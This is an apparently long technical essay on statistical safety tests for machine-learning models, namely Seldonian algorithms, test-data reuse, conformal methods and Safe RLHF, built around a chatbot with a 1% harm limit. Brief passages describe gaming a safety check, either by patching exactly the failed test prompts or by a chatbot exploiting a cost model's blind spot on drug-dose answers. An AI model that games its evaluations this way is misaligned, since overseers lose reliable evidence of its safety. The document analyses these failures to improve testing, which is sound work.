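The t-test, like other normal approximations, has the opposite fault of setting too small a margin when the sample contains few violations. With one violation in 300 responses, it puts the upper bound on the violation rate at 0.88%, so the model passes. As a result, a model just over the limit passes 20% of the time instead of the intended 5%. If the sample contains no violations, the margin is zero however small the sample, so two harmless responses would be enough to pass. A model with a 2% violation rate would pass such a two-response test 96% of the time.

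Thomas and colleagues defend approximate bounds by arguing that exact ones can require an impractical amount of data. They note that researchers routinely rely on the t-test and similar methods, even in high-risk medical studies. They concede that users may not know which false assumptions an algorithm makes, and they ask designers to state them. This defence is reasonable for the hiring example, where the prediction errors follow a bell curve and the t-test needed far less data, but it is weak for rare violations, because the exact binomial bound is just as easy to compute and its guarantee holds.

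### Choosing a candidate that will pass

The guarantee holds however the candidate is chosen, but a candidate chosen only to maximise the objective would often break the limit and fail the test. In step 2, the algorithm therefore looks for the best model that it predicts will pass. It predicts this by calculating the safety test's bound with the mean and spread from D₁, but with n₂ as the sample size, because the real test will have n₂ observations.

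Since a candidate at the edge of that prediction would fail about half the time, the algorithm doubles the t-test's margin during the search. In the preprint by Thomas and colleagues, it maximises the objective on D₁ subject to

mean₁ + 2 × t × s₁ / √n₂ ≤ 0,

where mean₁ and s₁ come from the selection data. The safety test itself still uses the ordinary margin.

We can work out how much the doubling helps a candidate that sits exactly at the edge of the stricter requirement. It passes if its mean on the test data is at most one ordinary margin higher than its mean on the selection data. The difference between the two means has a standard deviation of s√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). If the errors are normal and there is no overfitting, the chance of passing is

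Φ( t / √(1 + n₂/n₁) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The preprint's regression algorithms use 20% of the data for selection and 80% for the test, which gives a 77% chance. The code in UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* uses 40% and 60%, which gives 85%. Overfitting to the selection data would lower both figures.

The preprint's version for Hoeffding's inequality widens the margin by a factor of only √2. This may well be enough, since Hoeffding's margin is already much wider than the typical sampling error. In the hiring example, it was roughly 18 times the t-test's margin, so widening it by 41% adds far more in absolute terms than the t-test version does.

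Pessimism makes the returned model less useful, because the model has to stay further from the limit. Predicting the test result accurately would be better than doubling a margin by rule of thumb, and UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics* lists accurate prediction among the open problems.

The test result is especially hard to predict when violations are rare. To have an 80% chance of passing the exact test on 300 prompts, a chatbot needs a true violation rate of at most 0.074%, about a thirteenth of the limit. A small selection set can't identify such a model. On 75 selection prompts, a model with a violation rate of 0.5% has a 69% chance of showing no violations, and it then looks as good as one that never causes harm.

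The developers also have to decide how much data to hold back. If they have 375 labelled prompts, an 80% share gives them 300 for the test, and a clean record passes. A 60% share gives them only 225. Even a clean record then has an upper bound of 1.32%, so nothing can pass and the selection work is wasted. UMass Amherst calls its own 40/60 split arbitrary. One idea on its list of open problems is to let the selection step keep drawing data from the test set until the cost to the test outweighs the benefit of a better candidate. (The data it draws would then no longer be available for the test.)

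### No Solution Found

If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns No Solution Found. For the guarantee to hold, this output must count as satisfying the constraint, since no new model is deployed. Formally, the set of possible outputs includes No Solution Found, and its value of g is defined to be zero or negative.

The preprint by Thomas and colleagues has the opposite sign, g(NSF) > 0, which appears to be a mistake. With that sign, every refusal would count as a violation, and an algorithm with δ = 5% that refused more than 5% of the time would break its guarantee. The same passage states that an algorithm that always returns No Solution Found is Seldonian, which is true only if g(NSF) ≤ 0.

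The guarantee can't rule out an algorithm that always refuses, even though such an algorithm is useless. Thomas and colleagues instead rely on the objective, under which such an algorithm gets a low score.

After a refusal, users can keep the system they already had, but the preprint doesn't require that system to satisfy the constraint. Suppose the existing chatbot gives harmful responses 3% of the time and the candidate 1.5%. If passing requires no violations on 300 prompts, the candidate will pass only about 1% of the time, so the worse chatbot will nearly always stay in use.

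Developers can avoid this by comparing the new model with the current one. In an interface that UMass Amherst describes, the user labels each outcome 1 if it is undesirable and 0 if not. The estimate for each case is the new model's label minus the current model's, so

g(θ) = Pr(undesirable outcome under θ) − Pr(undesirable outcome under the current model).

Keeping the current model makes g exactly zero, so a refusal satisfies this constraint. The insulin experiment used the same type of constraint, with a penalty for low blood sugar instead of the 0-or-1 label.

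A refusal can mean that there are too few data, that the candidate is bad, or that the user has asked for something impossible. In the hiring example, no line can keep both the gap in mean predictions and the gap in mean errors within 0.1, because the groups' mean aptitudes differ by 2 and so the two gaps always differ by 2 as well. Thomas and colleagues consider the ability to refuse such a request an advantage. But the algorithm doesn't report the reason for a refusal, so the user can't tell whether to collect more data or change the constraint. UMass Amherst warns that a user who tries again needs entirely new data for the safety test.

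### What δ limits

In symbols, the guarantee is

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where a(D) is the output of algorithm a on dataset D. Thomas and colleagues emphasise that D is the only source of randomness in this expression. If someone ran the algorithm on many independent datasets from the same distribution, it would return a violating model on at most a fraction δ of them in the long run.

The 1% limit in the example is separate from δ. The limit is part of g and caps how often a model gives a harmful response. A returned model with a true rate of 0.9% satisfies the constraint, even though it gives nine harmful responses per thousand on average. δ caps how often the algorithm returns a model whose true rate is above 1%.

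The probability that a returned model complies is a different quantity again, and the guarantee doesn't fix it. Suppose that 90% of the candidates that reach the 300-prompt test have a violation rate just over 1%, and the other 10% have a rate of 0.5%. In 1,000 runs on independent datasets, one would expect roughly these results:

| | Violating candidates | Compliant candidates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
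| Returned | 44 | 22 | 66 |
| No Solution Found | 856 | 78 | 934 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The algorithm returns a violator in 4.4% of runs, so the guarantee holds. But 44 of the 66 models it returns are violators. The test does lower the share of violators, from 90% of candidates to about two thirds of returned models. Violating candidates are so common, though, that the 4.9% of them that pass still outnumber the compliant models that pass.

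An algorithm could ignore the data, return a known violator 5% of the time and refuse to return a model the other 95%. It would satisfy the definition for δ = 5%, although every model it returned would violate the constraint.

The two quantities are related through how often the algorithm returns anything:

Pr( violator | a model is returned ) ≤ δ / Pr( a model is returned ).

So if an algorithm almost always returns a model, as the insulin algorithm did after 180 days of data, at most slightly more than δ of the models it returns violate the constraint. In the chatbot example, the algorithm returns a model in only 6.6% of runs, and the formula allows up to 75% of those models to be violators.

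More test data would reduce the share of violators among the returned models, mainly because compliant models would pass more often. With 3,000 prompts and the same mix of candidates, the share would be about 25%, or about 8% if δ were also set to 1%. Better candidates would reduce it too. If half of them complied, the share with 300 prompts would be 18%. So the reliability of the returned models depends on how the algorithm chooses its candidate, even though the guarantee doesn't.

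The example is deliberately unfavourable, and its violators barely exceed the limit. If their true rate were 2%, only about 9% of the returned models would be violators. A developer who finds a rate of 1.01% almost as acceptable as 0.99% has little reason to worry that two thirds of the returned models in the original example were violators.

Thomas and colleagues deliberately chose this form of guarantee, which places the constraint on the algorithm instead of on a particular model. They argue that a model is either safe or not, so it makes no sense to speak of the probability that it is safe. That is correct if g(θ) is a fixed unknown number. But a company that runs many projects can still ask what share of its released models comply, and the answer depends on the mix of candidates, which the safety test doesn't measure.

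Later descriptions make the guarantee easier to misread. In *Seldonian Toolkit*, Hoag, Kostas and colleagues describe a user who sets δ = 0.001, asking for a model with at least 99.9% confidence that it will satisfy the constraint on unseen data. By the original definition, this means that the algorithm returns a model that violates the constraint on at most one dataset in a thousand. A reader could easily think it means that a returned model has a 99.9% chance of complying.

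### Is the guarantee worth its cost?

An obvious drawback of the test is that it can need a lot of data. In a made-up house-price example, Hoag and colleagues required a model to be similarly accurate in two zip codes, and their algorithm returned nothing until it had about 1,000 data points. Ordinary linear regression returned a model at every sample size, but the model always broke the limit. Some of the data requirement comes from loose bounds and could fall as statisticians find tighter ones, but some is unavoidable, because the chatbot's limit requires 299 clean prompts whatever the algorithm.

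It also isn't known whether the simple algorithm is consistent, which roughly means that it will find a good solution with enough data if one exists. UMass Amherst lists this as an open problem. The researchers have proved consistency only for a different Seldonian algorithm, which they designed to make the proof easier.

Thomas and colleagues argue that a shortage of data does not justify going straight back to methods without any guarantee. One fallback they suggest is a weaker standard that lets the algorithm return a model unless a third party could use the same data to show with high confidence that it breaks the limit. This standard would work badly for the chatbot. On 300 prompts, it takes seven violations to show at 95% confidence that the true rate is above 1%, so a model with six or fewer could go into use. A model with a true rate of 2% would pass 61% of the time, compared with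 14.9% under the naive criterion. The weaker standard would protect the developers from a charge of negligence but would do little to protect users. Thomas and colleagues prefer quasi-Seldonian algorithms as a compromise.

Refusing to answer does little harm when a tolerable system is already in place, such as a doctor's existing insulin settings. Thomas and colleagues concede that some applications need a decision every time, and that their framework may not suit them. They also don't think designers can eliminate refusals by promising a stronger guarantee. UMass Amherst argues that an algorithm that had to be certain of avoiding harm could never act, so users have to choose a tolerable probability of failure and accept that the data won't always support it.

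The guarantee also covers only the constraint that the user writes down. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework doesn't give machines human values or prevent harms that the user never considered. They let users define undesirable behaviour because a doctor or hiring manager may understand the possible harms better than the algorithm's designer. The user needs to recognise this behaviour, but doesn't need to know which models cause it.

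An example in the preprint shows that the choice of fairness definition can decide the result. Suppose half of all applicants to a college would graduate. A model predicts that every man will graduate, and it predicts correctly for every woman. Its mean error is 0.5 for men and zero for women, so it fails a limit on the gap in mean errors. But it passes under *equality of opportunity*, which compares only the applicants who would graduate, because it makes no errors for those applicants in either group. The safety test would be equally valid with either definition, but with the second it would miss the bias in favour of men however much data it used.

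Letting users write their own definitions also increases the amount of data needed. UMass Amherst describes an interface by Stephen Giguere in which the user types a formula built from quantities such as each group's error rate. The program computes a confidence interval for each quantity and combines the least favourable ends to get an upper bound on g. For the difference between two equally noisy and independent averages, this adds the two margins together. A direct test of the difference would have a margin only 1/√2 times as wide, so the interface needs about twice as much data for the same precision, and more once it divides δ among the intervals.

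## What happens when test data are reused

The safety test's guarantee covers one candidate and one use of the test data. Developers whose chatbot fails will want to change it and test it again. If they reuse the same prompts, the first result has helped shape the second candidate, so the test data have become selection data and the proof no longer applies. How much harm this does depends mainly on how much the developers learn from each failure. Collecting new prompts for every attempt avoids this problem, but the overall risk of a false pass still grows with each attempt.

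### New prompts for every attempt

If the developers draw 300 new prompts each time, every test is valid on its own, however they arrived at the model. Whatever happened in earlier tests, a violating model passes the next one with probability at most δ. But a developer who keeps trying gets many chances. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the probability of at least one false pass in k independent tests as

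1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ.

A chatbot just over the 1% limit passes the strict 300-prompt test 4.9% of the time. After 20 attempts with such chatbots, the chance that at least one has passed is about 63%, the same as for 20 models tested side by side. A team that kept trying until one passed would need about 20 attempts on average.

The risk is much lower if the changes improve the model. Suppose successive versions have true violation rates of 3%, 2% and 1.5% before the developers reach one that complies. The chance that any of these three versions passes is about 1.3%. Repeated testing is most dangerous when the changes have little effect and the model's violation rate stays just above the limit.

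Developers who don't know how many attempts they will need can test the first model at δ/2, the second at δ/4, the third at δ/8 and so on. These levels never add up to more than δ. The first attempt then takes 368 prompts without a violation instead of 299, and each later attempt takes about 69 more than the one before.

### The Bonferroni correction

Dividing δ by the number of models is called the *Bonferroni correction*. For the 20 chatbots, it raised the requirement from 299 violation-free prompts to 597. The correction works for any list of models fixed before the developers see results. The errors don't have to be independent, so developers can test all the models on the same prompts.

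Adding models to the list requires few extra clean prompts, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. A list of a thousand models requires 986 clean prompts.

The correction also makes developers reject more good models. On 597 prompts, an uncorrected test would allow one violation, and a model with a true violation rate of 0.5% would pass 20% of the time. The corrected test allows none, so the same model passes only 5% of the time.

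The count has to cover every model that anyone tested on those prompts, including abandoned versions, other teams' models and the settings that an automatic search rejected. Leaving out the failures makes the correction too small.

### When each change depends on earlier results

Developers rarely decide in advance exactly which models they will test. Suppose they plan to adjust the system prompt if the first model shows five violations or fewer, and to retrain the model if it shows more. They will test two models, but which one they test second depends on the first model's results. Any of the three possible models could falsely pass on the data, so the correction has to divide δ by three.

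*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves the general version of this. If the earlier results can take at most N values, and an error has probability at most β for each fixed value, then the probability of an error in the next step is at most Nβ. The correction therefore depends on how much each test reveals.

The table applies this to 20 tests of chatbots on the same prompts, with a 1% limit and δ = 5%. The developers stop testing as soon as a chatbot passes in every row except the second.

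| What the developers learn from each test | Models they could end up testing | Violation-free prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 20 | 597 |
| Pass or fail, and they continue after a pass | about 1 million | 1,678 |
| Number of violations, with ten or more reported as one result | about 10¹⁹ | 4,662 |
| Exact number of violations | about 10⁸¹ | about 19,000 |
| Which prompts caused violations | more than any number of prompts can cover | no number is enough |

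The first row needs only the ordinary Bonferroni correction, provided that nothing else about the test prompts leaks out. If each test reveals just "pass" or "fail" and the developers stop at the first "pass", they test another model only when every earlier one has failed. Their plan therefore determines all 20 models in advance, even if they don't think of each one until the previous one has failed.

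Counting can't help in the last row, because each extra prompt doubles the number of possible patterns of violations but lowers a violator's chance of a clean record by only about 1%. False passes can also happen in practice. If a chatbot with a true violation rate of 2% fails on six of 300 prompts, the developers can read those six and add a rule that refuses exactly them, like the assistant that learned to refuse only the harmful requests in its sample. Reusing the 300 prompts just once then guarantees that the chatbot passes the strict test, though its true violation rate is still about 2%.

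Reading failed examples is a normal way to debug a model, so developers should do it with selection data and keep the transcripts from the final test hidden.

The bounds in the middle rows are worst cases. A developer who sees only "seven violations" would find it hard to exploit that number, and the true risk is probably far smaller than the count of possible models suggests. But the counting argument holds no matter how developers make their choices. Dwork and colleagues use it for SparseValidate, a method that answers yes-or-no questions about the test data and limits how often it gives the rarer answer. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed a leaderboard for machine-learning competitions that also reveals little about the test data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) notes that their proof relies on the length of the record of results.

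### How harmless-looking checks add up

Developers can overfit to test data without seeing any individual example. To demonstrate this, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test (or *holdout*) examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label of +1 or −1. The variables carried no information about the label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

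In one simulation, an analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training set and used the holdout to confirm each one. The analyst kept a variable only if its correlation had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. A classifier then predicted the label by combining the 500 selected variables in a vote. It appeared to be right more than 63% of the time on the holdout, but it did no better than chance on new data.

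Simple arithmetic explains the size of the effect. With 10,000 examples, a useless variable's correlation with the label has a standard deviation of 0.01. About 500 of the 10,000 variables pass both checks by luck, and their average correlation on the holdout is about 0.015. One such variable would appear to predict the label correctly about 50.6% of the time, but 500 of them combined would appear to do so 63% of the time.

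Cross-validation wouldn't have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the variables and to judge the final classifier.

### The reusable holdout

To prevent this, Dwork and colleagues put an algorithm called Thresholdout between the developers and the holdout. The developers can do what they like with the training data, but can learn about the holdout only by asking for averages, such as the share of harmful responses from a particular model. For each query, the algorithm works as follows:

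1. It calculates the average on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold T, with some random noise added to the comparison, it returns the training average.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average plus noise and deducts one from a budget B.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is σ for a released average, 2σ for the threshold and 4σ for each comparison.

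In most cases the developers learn only that their training result was about right. The noise hides the influence of any single holdout example, so replacing one example changes the probability of any set of answers by only a small factor. This property is called *differential privacy*. Researchers developed it to protect people's records, but it also stops developers from learning enough about particular test examples to tailor a model to them.

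The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every answer is within a tolerance τ of the truth until the developers have used up the budget by overfitting. One version of the required holdout size works out at

n ≥ 1,536 × B × ln(4m/δ) / τ²,

where m is the number of queries. Because m appears only inside a logarithm, the holdout can answer a huge number of queries as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

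The constant makes the theorem useless for the chatbot. With 20 queries, δ = 5%, a tolerance of one percentage point and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 113 million prompts. If the developers had fixed the 20 models in advance, about 33,000 would have been enough by Hoeffding's and Boole's inequalities.

Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof aren't meant for direct use. In their experiment, they set T to 0.04 and used much less noise than the proof requires. Thresholdout then prevented the overfitting on random data, and when 20 of the variables carried information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. But Thresholdout's answers could be wrong by up to four percentage points, which is four times the chatbot's limit. For a limit on rare violations, revealing only "pass" or "fail" and dividing δ is simpler and needs far less data.

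### Does reuse do much harm in practice?

Researchers reuse popular benchmarks for years, but two studies from 2019 found that this did less damage than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for two heavily reused image-recognition benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, usually by a wider margin. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the latest models' gains should have shrunk on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

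In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors could check their models repeatedly against one part of the test data, but the organisers used a second part only once, to decide the final ranking. The two sets of scores agreed well in most competitions, with little sign of substantial overfitting.

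This may be because similar models make similar mistakes, so testing many of them gives fewer separate chances of a lucky score. It may also be because most improvements come from general ideas, such as a better network design, rather than from attention to individual test images. The inflated top scores that Xu and colleagues found don't settle the question for language models, because they came from choosing among finished models rather than from changing models in response to earlier results.

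This evidence is only mildly reassuring for an alignment constraint. The usual ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, so correcting a model's answers on three of them raises its accuracy by 0.006 percentage points. On the chatbot's 300 prompts, removing three violations can turn a failure into a result with no violations. The 2019 studies also tested whether scores and rankings held up, whereas a false pass depends on which side of a limit the model falls. A small bias can move a model across that limit without changing the rankings.

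### Learn then Test

Some newer methods use the same data to choose a model and to certify it. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) starts with a trained model and an adjustable setting, such as the risk score above which a filter blocks a prompt. For each possible setting, the method uses calibration data to test the hypothesis that the system breaks the limit, and approves the setting if that hypothesis is rejected. A correction for multiple tests ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every approved setting complies. Developers can then pick the most useful approved setting, even if they measure usefulness on the same data.

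The Bonferroni correction is one way to produce the list, but *fixed-sequence testing* often needs less data. The developers rank the settings before seeing the calibration data, usually from the safest to the most permissive. They then test the settings in that order, each at the full δ, and stop at the first failure.

This procedure needs no division of δ because it can approve a violating setting only if it approves the earliest violator in the order. That setting is fixed in advance and tested once, so the probability of wrongly approving it is at most δ. With 20 filter cutoffs, the developers need 299 clean prompts instead of 597. By contrast, a developer who retries until something passes continues after a failure and stops after a pass. The guarantee holds even if the order is badly chosen, but the procedure approves nothing if the first setting fails.

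Like the safety test's guarantee, this one holds with high probability. It assumes that the calibration examples are independent draws from the true distribution, and that the developers fixed the model and the list of settings without using those examples. If no setting passes and the developers retrain the model, running the method again on the same calibration data brings back the problem of adaptive reuse.

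Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on several tasks. In one, an image classifier had to reject images unlike its training data while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of normal ones. The sets of possible labels it produced could miss the right answer at most 1% of the time. They set δ to 10% and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits, each with 8,000 images for calibration and 2,000 for checking. A more elaborate method related to fixed-sequence testing broke the limits in 10% of the splits, the most that δ allowed. Bounds that hold for all settings at once, like the uniform convergence bounds described earlier, performed poorly.

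### SNPL and algorithmic stability

Learn then Test works best with one or a few settings in a natural order. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025), short for "safe noisy policy learning", considers a long list of candidates with no such order. In its main example, a technology company had 2,949 candidate policies for choosing which users should get text messages. The chosen policy had to improve user retention without raising the cost of messages by more than 50%.

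SNPL uses all the data twice. It first adds Laplace noise to each policy's estimated safety bound and shortlists the policies that seem to comply. It then tests these on the same data at a stricter error level and returns the best one that passes. If none passes, it keeps the existing policy.

The second step is valid because the noise makes the shortlist *stable* in the sense of differential privacy, meaning that replacing one observation barely changes the probability of any particular shortlist. The shortlist therefore can't depend much on chance variation in the sample, and a modest correction accounts for the remaining dependence. With the experiment's settings, this correction lowers the permitted error from 10% to about 8.1%, which SNPL then divides among about ten shortlisted policies, whereas a Bonferroni correction would divide 10% among all 2,949.

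The guarantee again holds with high probability. It assumes that observations are independent, that outcomes fall within a known range, and that the data come from an experiment where the chance of receiving each treatment is known. One version holds at any sample size, and a less cautious one relies on large-sample approximations. The list of candidates must also be fixed in advance. In the experiment, the company had used most of its 1.2 million observations to create the 2,949 policies, which left only about 13,000 for SNPL. SNPL can therefore choose and test a policy on the same data, but it still needs separate data for creating the candidates.

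Cho and colleagues compared SNPL with Bonferroni and with ordinary splits in 300 simulations that resampled the 13,000 observations. With 12,000 observations and the stricter version of the guarantee, SNPL never returned a policy that violated the constraint, and it returned a new policy 99.3% of the time, compared with at most 34% for the other methods.

However, the noise in this experiment was very large. By the paper's formulas, its scale at 12,000 observations was about 29, while the outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so the shortlist must have been close to a random draw. This doesn't undermine the guarantee, since a random shortlist can't favour lucky errors. But it suggests that much of the advantage came from testing only ten policies on all the data. Picking ten at random and using a Bonferroni correction for those ten might have worked about as well.

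That would also explain why SNPL did worse on simulated data with clearer differences between policies. SNPL returned a new policy about 20% of the time on those data, while Bonferroni, which considered every candidate, did so 54% to 63% of the time.

### Conformal Policy Control

*Conformal methods* use calibration data to set a threshold so that the expected loss on the next case stays below a target. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to choosing a policy. The method starts from an old policy known to be safe and moves towards a new one, optimised for performance, as far as the data allow.

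The method caps how much more often the system may take an action than the old policy did. If the old policy gives a certain answer 1% of the time, the new one gives it 20% of the time and the cap β is 5, the combined policy gives it about 5% of the time, before rescaling so that the probabilities add to one. To choose β, the method reweights outcomes from the old policy, as in importance sampling, and adds an allowance for the worst possible next outcome. It starts with the smallest β and raises it until the estimated risk would exceed the limit.

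This guarantee concerns the average. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the limit α is below one half, the expected loss is at most

α + (1 − α)ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration example were replaced. With a 1% limit, keeping the excess below 0.1 percentage points requires ε to be about 0.001, so replacing one example may change β by only about 0.1% on average.

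A guarantee about the average violation rate is weaker than the guarantee the safety test gives. Suppose that for nine datasets out of ten, a method deploys a chatbot with a violation rate of 0.5%, and for the tenth it deploys one with a rate of 5.5%. The average is exactly 1%, so the method meets a 1% limit on average, but it breaks the limit 10% of the time. The average may be what matters to a company with many small deployments, but it is little help in judging whether a single important release complies.

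The method also needs a starting policy whose true risk is already within the limit, and the developers must be able to calculate how likely each policy is to take each action. The exact weights require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations that the proof doesn't cover.

Prinster and colleagues tested a related method on a language model's answers to medical questions. They used it to choose a confidence threshold, and a filter removed the claims that scored below it. They aimed to keep the share of false claims among those left below a target. Over 25 random splits, the average share stayed at or below every target. Learn then Test also met the targets but removed more true claims, because it has to protect against unlucky calibration data as well as keep the average low.

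They tested the full method on simulated sequence design, in which a small language model proposed sequences, some of them infeasible. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals rose above 80%. The method kept it near the chosen limit, and limits somewhat above 60% led to slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. These limits are far looser than a 1% cap on harmful responses. With a cap that low, a calibration set of a few hundred examples would contain only a handful of violations from which to choose β.

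## How the problem arises in language models

In the example of the chatbot with a 1% limit, people read every response and counted the harmful ones. Training a chatbot produces far too many responses for people to read, so developers train another model to score them and apply the constraint to the score. A test on new prompts can show that the average score is low enough, but it can't correct a score that measures harm inaccurately.

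Sampling error enters at several stages. The scoring model learns from a limited number of human judgements. During training, developers estimate the chatbot's average score from a limited number of prompts and responses. They then use evaluation results to choose among checkpoints, which adds the selection effect.

### Learning a score for harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A *reward model* learns to score the preferred responses higher, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores.

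Because helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) had annotators rank responses separately for each. They also labelled each response safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a *cost model*, which assigns a score C(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. A higher cost means more harm.

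The cost model assumes that people's rankings follow the Bradley-Terry formula:

Pr(people judge y more harmful than y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(C(x, y′) − C(x, y))).

If the cost of y is one point higher than that of y′, people should judge y more harmful 73% of the time. The formula uses only the difference between the costs, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the rankings equally well. To fix the zero point, Dai and colleagues added a term to the training loss that uses the safety labels to push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe ones below it.

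Even people find harm hard to judge consistently. Annotators agreed on safety 66.5% of the time, compared with 61.7% when a single ranking had to cover both helpfulness and safety. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds ranked 70.4% of test pairs correctly and classified 85.8% of responses correctly as safe or unsafe. This is accurate enough to steer training, but not to check a 1% limit by counting the responses it classifies as unsafe. If a chatbot gave harmful responses 2% of the time, a cost model that was wrong 14% of the time would make about seven mistakes for every harmful response.

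### Safe RLHF's constraint on average cost

Dai and colleagues would have liked every response to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they constrained the average instead:

E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where d is a number that developers can raise to make the limit stricter.

An average can hide serious failures. If 95% of responses have a cost of −3 and 5% have a cost of +20, the average cost is −1.85, so the model satisfies the constraint with d = 0 even though one response in 20 is very harmful.

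Safe RLHF enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier based on a moving average of the estimated cost. Dai and colleagues found that this balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. But whenever the constraint binds, the method still brings the chatbot's estimated cost up to the limit, so the true cost should exceed the limit about half the time.

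The method still made the chatbot much safer. Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and trained it in three rounds, adding prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. By the annotators' labels, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Sampling error can't explain a fall of that size, but the method doesn't limit the probability of returning a model that violates the constraint.

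### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add that guarantee. Philip Thomas, the first author of the *Science* paper, co-supervised the work. Their algorithm, HC-RLHF, is a Seldonian version of Safe RLHF with the constraint function

g(θ) = E[C(x, y)] − τ,

where τ is the highest average cost allowed and is zero or negative.

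The algorithm trains its candidate on the selection data under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

average cost + K × (standard deviation of the costs) ≤ τ.

K is the sum of two margins:

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n₂.

Here B is the number of responses in one training step, n₂ is the number of test prompts, and t is about 1.28 for δ = 10%. The first term allows for noise in estimates from small batches. The second is twice the safety test's margin, as in the original algorithm. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 because they balanced safety and helpfulness well in practice.

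In the experiments, four processors handled 32 responses each, and the test set had 4,000 prompts. If B is the combined 128 responses, K is about 0.5, so the candidate's average cost must be half a standard deviation below the limit. The safety test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations.

The safety test uses the t-test bound, which suits this constraint better than it suited counts of rare violations, because costs vary continuously and the sample is large. (The printed pseudocode omits τ and compares the average cost with zero, which would be too lenient for any negative τ. The definition of g makes the intended test clear.)

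The proof is the usual one for a test on held-out data. It assumes that the average test cost is normally distributed and that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

### No failures in 30 trials

To estimate how often HC-RLHF returns a violating model, Chittepu and colleagues ran it 30 times on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, with τ = 0 and δ = 10%. Each run used 1,000 training examples. All 30 returned models met the limit on a large held-out dataset.

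With no failures in 30 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, so the result only just supports a rate below 10%. Even this overstates the evidence, because the trials weren't fully independent. Chittepu and colleagues created the 30 training sets by bootstrap resampling, which draws repeatedly from the same pool of data.

All 30 candidates also passed the safety test, so the results would have been the same without it. The pessimistic training constraint probably explains this. A candidate half a standard deviation below the limit will pass a test with a margin of 0.02 standard deviations unless it has badly overfitted. The trials therefore show that the training step produced compliant candidates. To find out whether the test catches violators, the researchers would have had to run it on candidates slightly over the limit.

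Another experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five values of the limit τ, using Llama3.2-3B, 72,000 training examples and 4,000 test examples. Both methods met the limit at τ = 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met it at −9 and −12.

Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this single trial can't establish a failure rate. If sampling error makes Safe RLHF break a binding limit half the time, two violations in two attempts would not be surprising. But training may instead have failed to bring the cost down to the limit. Anything more than a tiny violation would suggest this, because with 72,000 examples the standard error of the average cost is only about 0.004 standard deviations. The published results show only whether each model met the limit, so we can't tell which cause was responsible.

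The rewards are another sign that the two training runs differed in more than their constraints. When both models gave responses that the cost model classified as safe, HC-RLHF's response had the higher reward 70% of the time for Llama3.2-3B and 92% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B. A stricter limit can't improve the best result that a perfect optimiser could reach, so the higher reward probably came from a better optimisation method or a luckier run, which may also have helped HC-RLHF meet the strict limits.

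### A guarantee about a score

HC-RLHF's guarantee concerns the average cost, as the cost model measures it. It says nothing directly about how often the chatbot causes harm.

A cost of zero is less closely tied to harm here than in Safe RLHF, because Chittepu and colleagues left out the term that fixed the zero point and trained their cost model only on rankings. Adding a constant to all its scores would not change how well they fit the rankings, so incidental details of training, such as the starting weights, help determine which responses score below zero. They still treat a cost above zero as harmful, but an average cost of at most zero doesn't correspond to any fixed level of harm. The scores can, however, show which of two chatbots is safer according to the cost model.

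New test prompts don't reveal mistakes in the cost model. Suppose the rankings included few dangerous answers about drug doses, so the cost model gives such answers a low cost. The chatbot then learns to give them freely, since they are helpful and appear harmless. The same cost model would give these answers a low cost on 4,000 new prompts or 4 million, so the chatbot would pass.

The mistake began as sampling error, because another set of rankings might have included more of these answers. Once developers have trained the cost model, though, the mistake affects every later measurement in the same way. The safety test accounts only for random error in the average over test prompts and responses.

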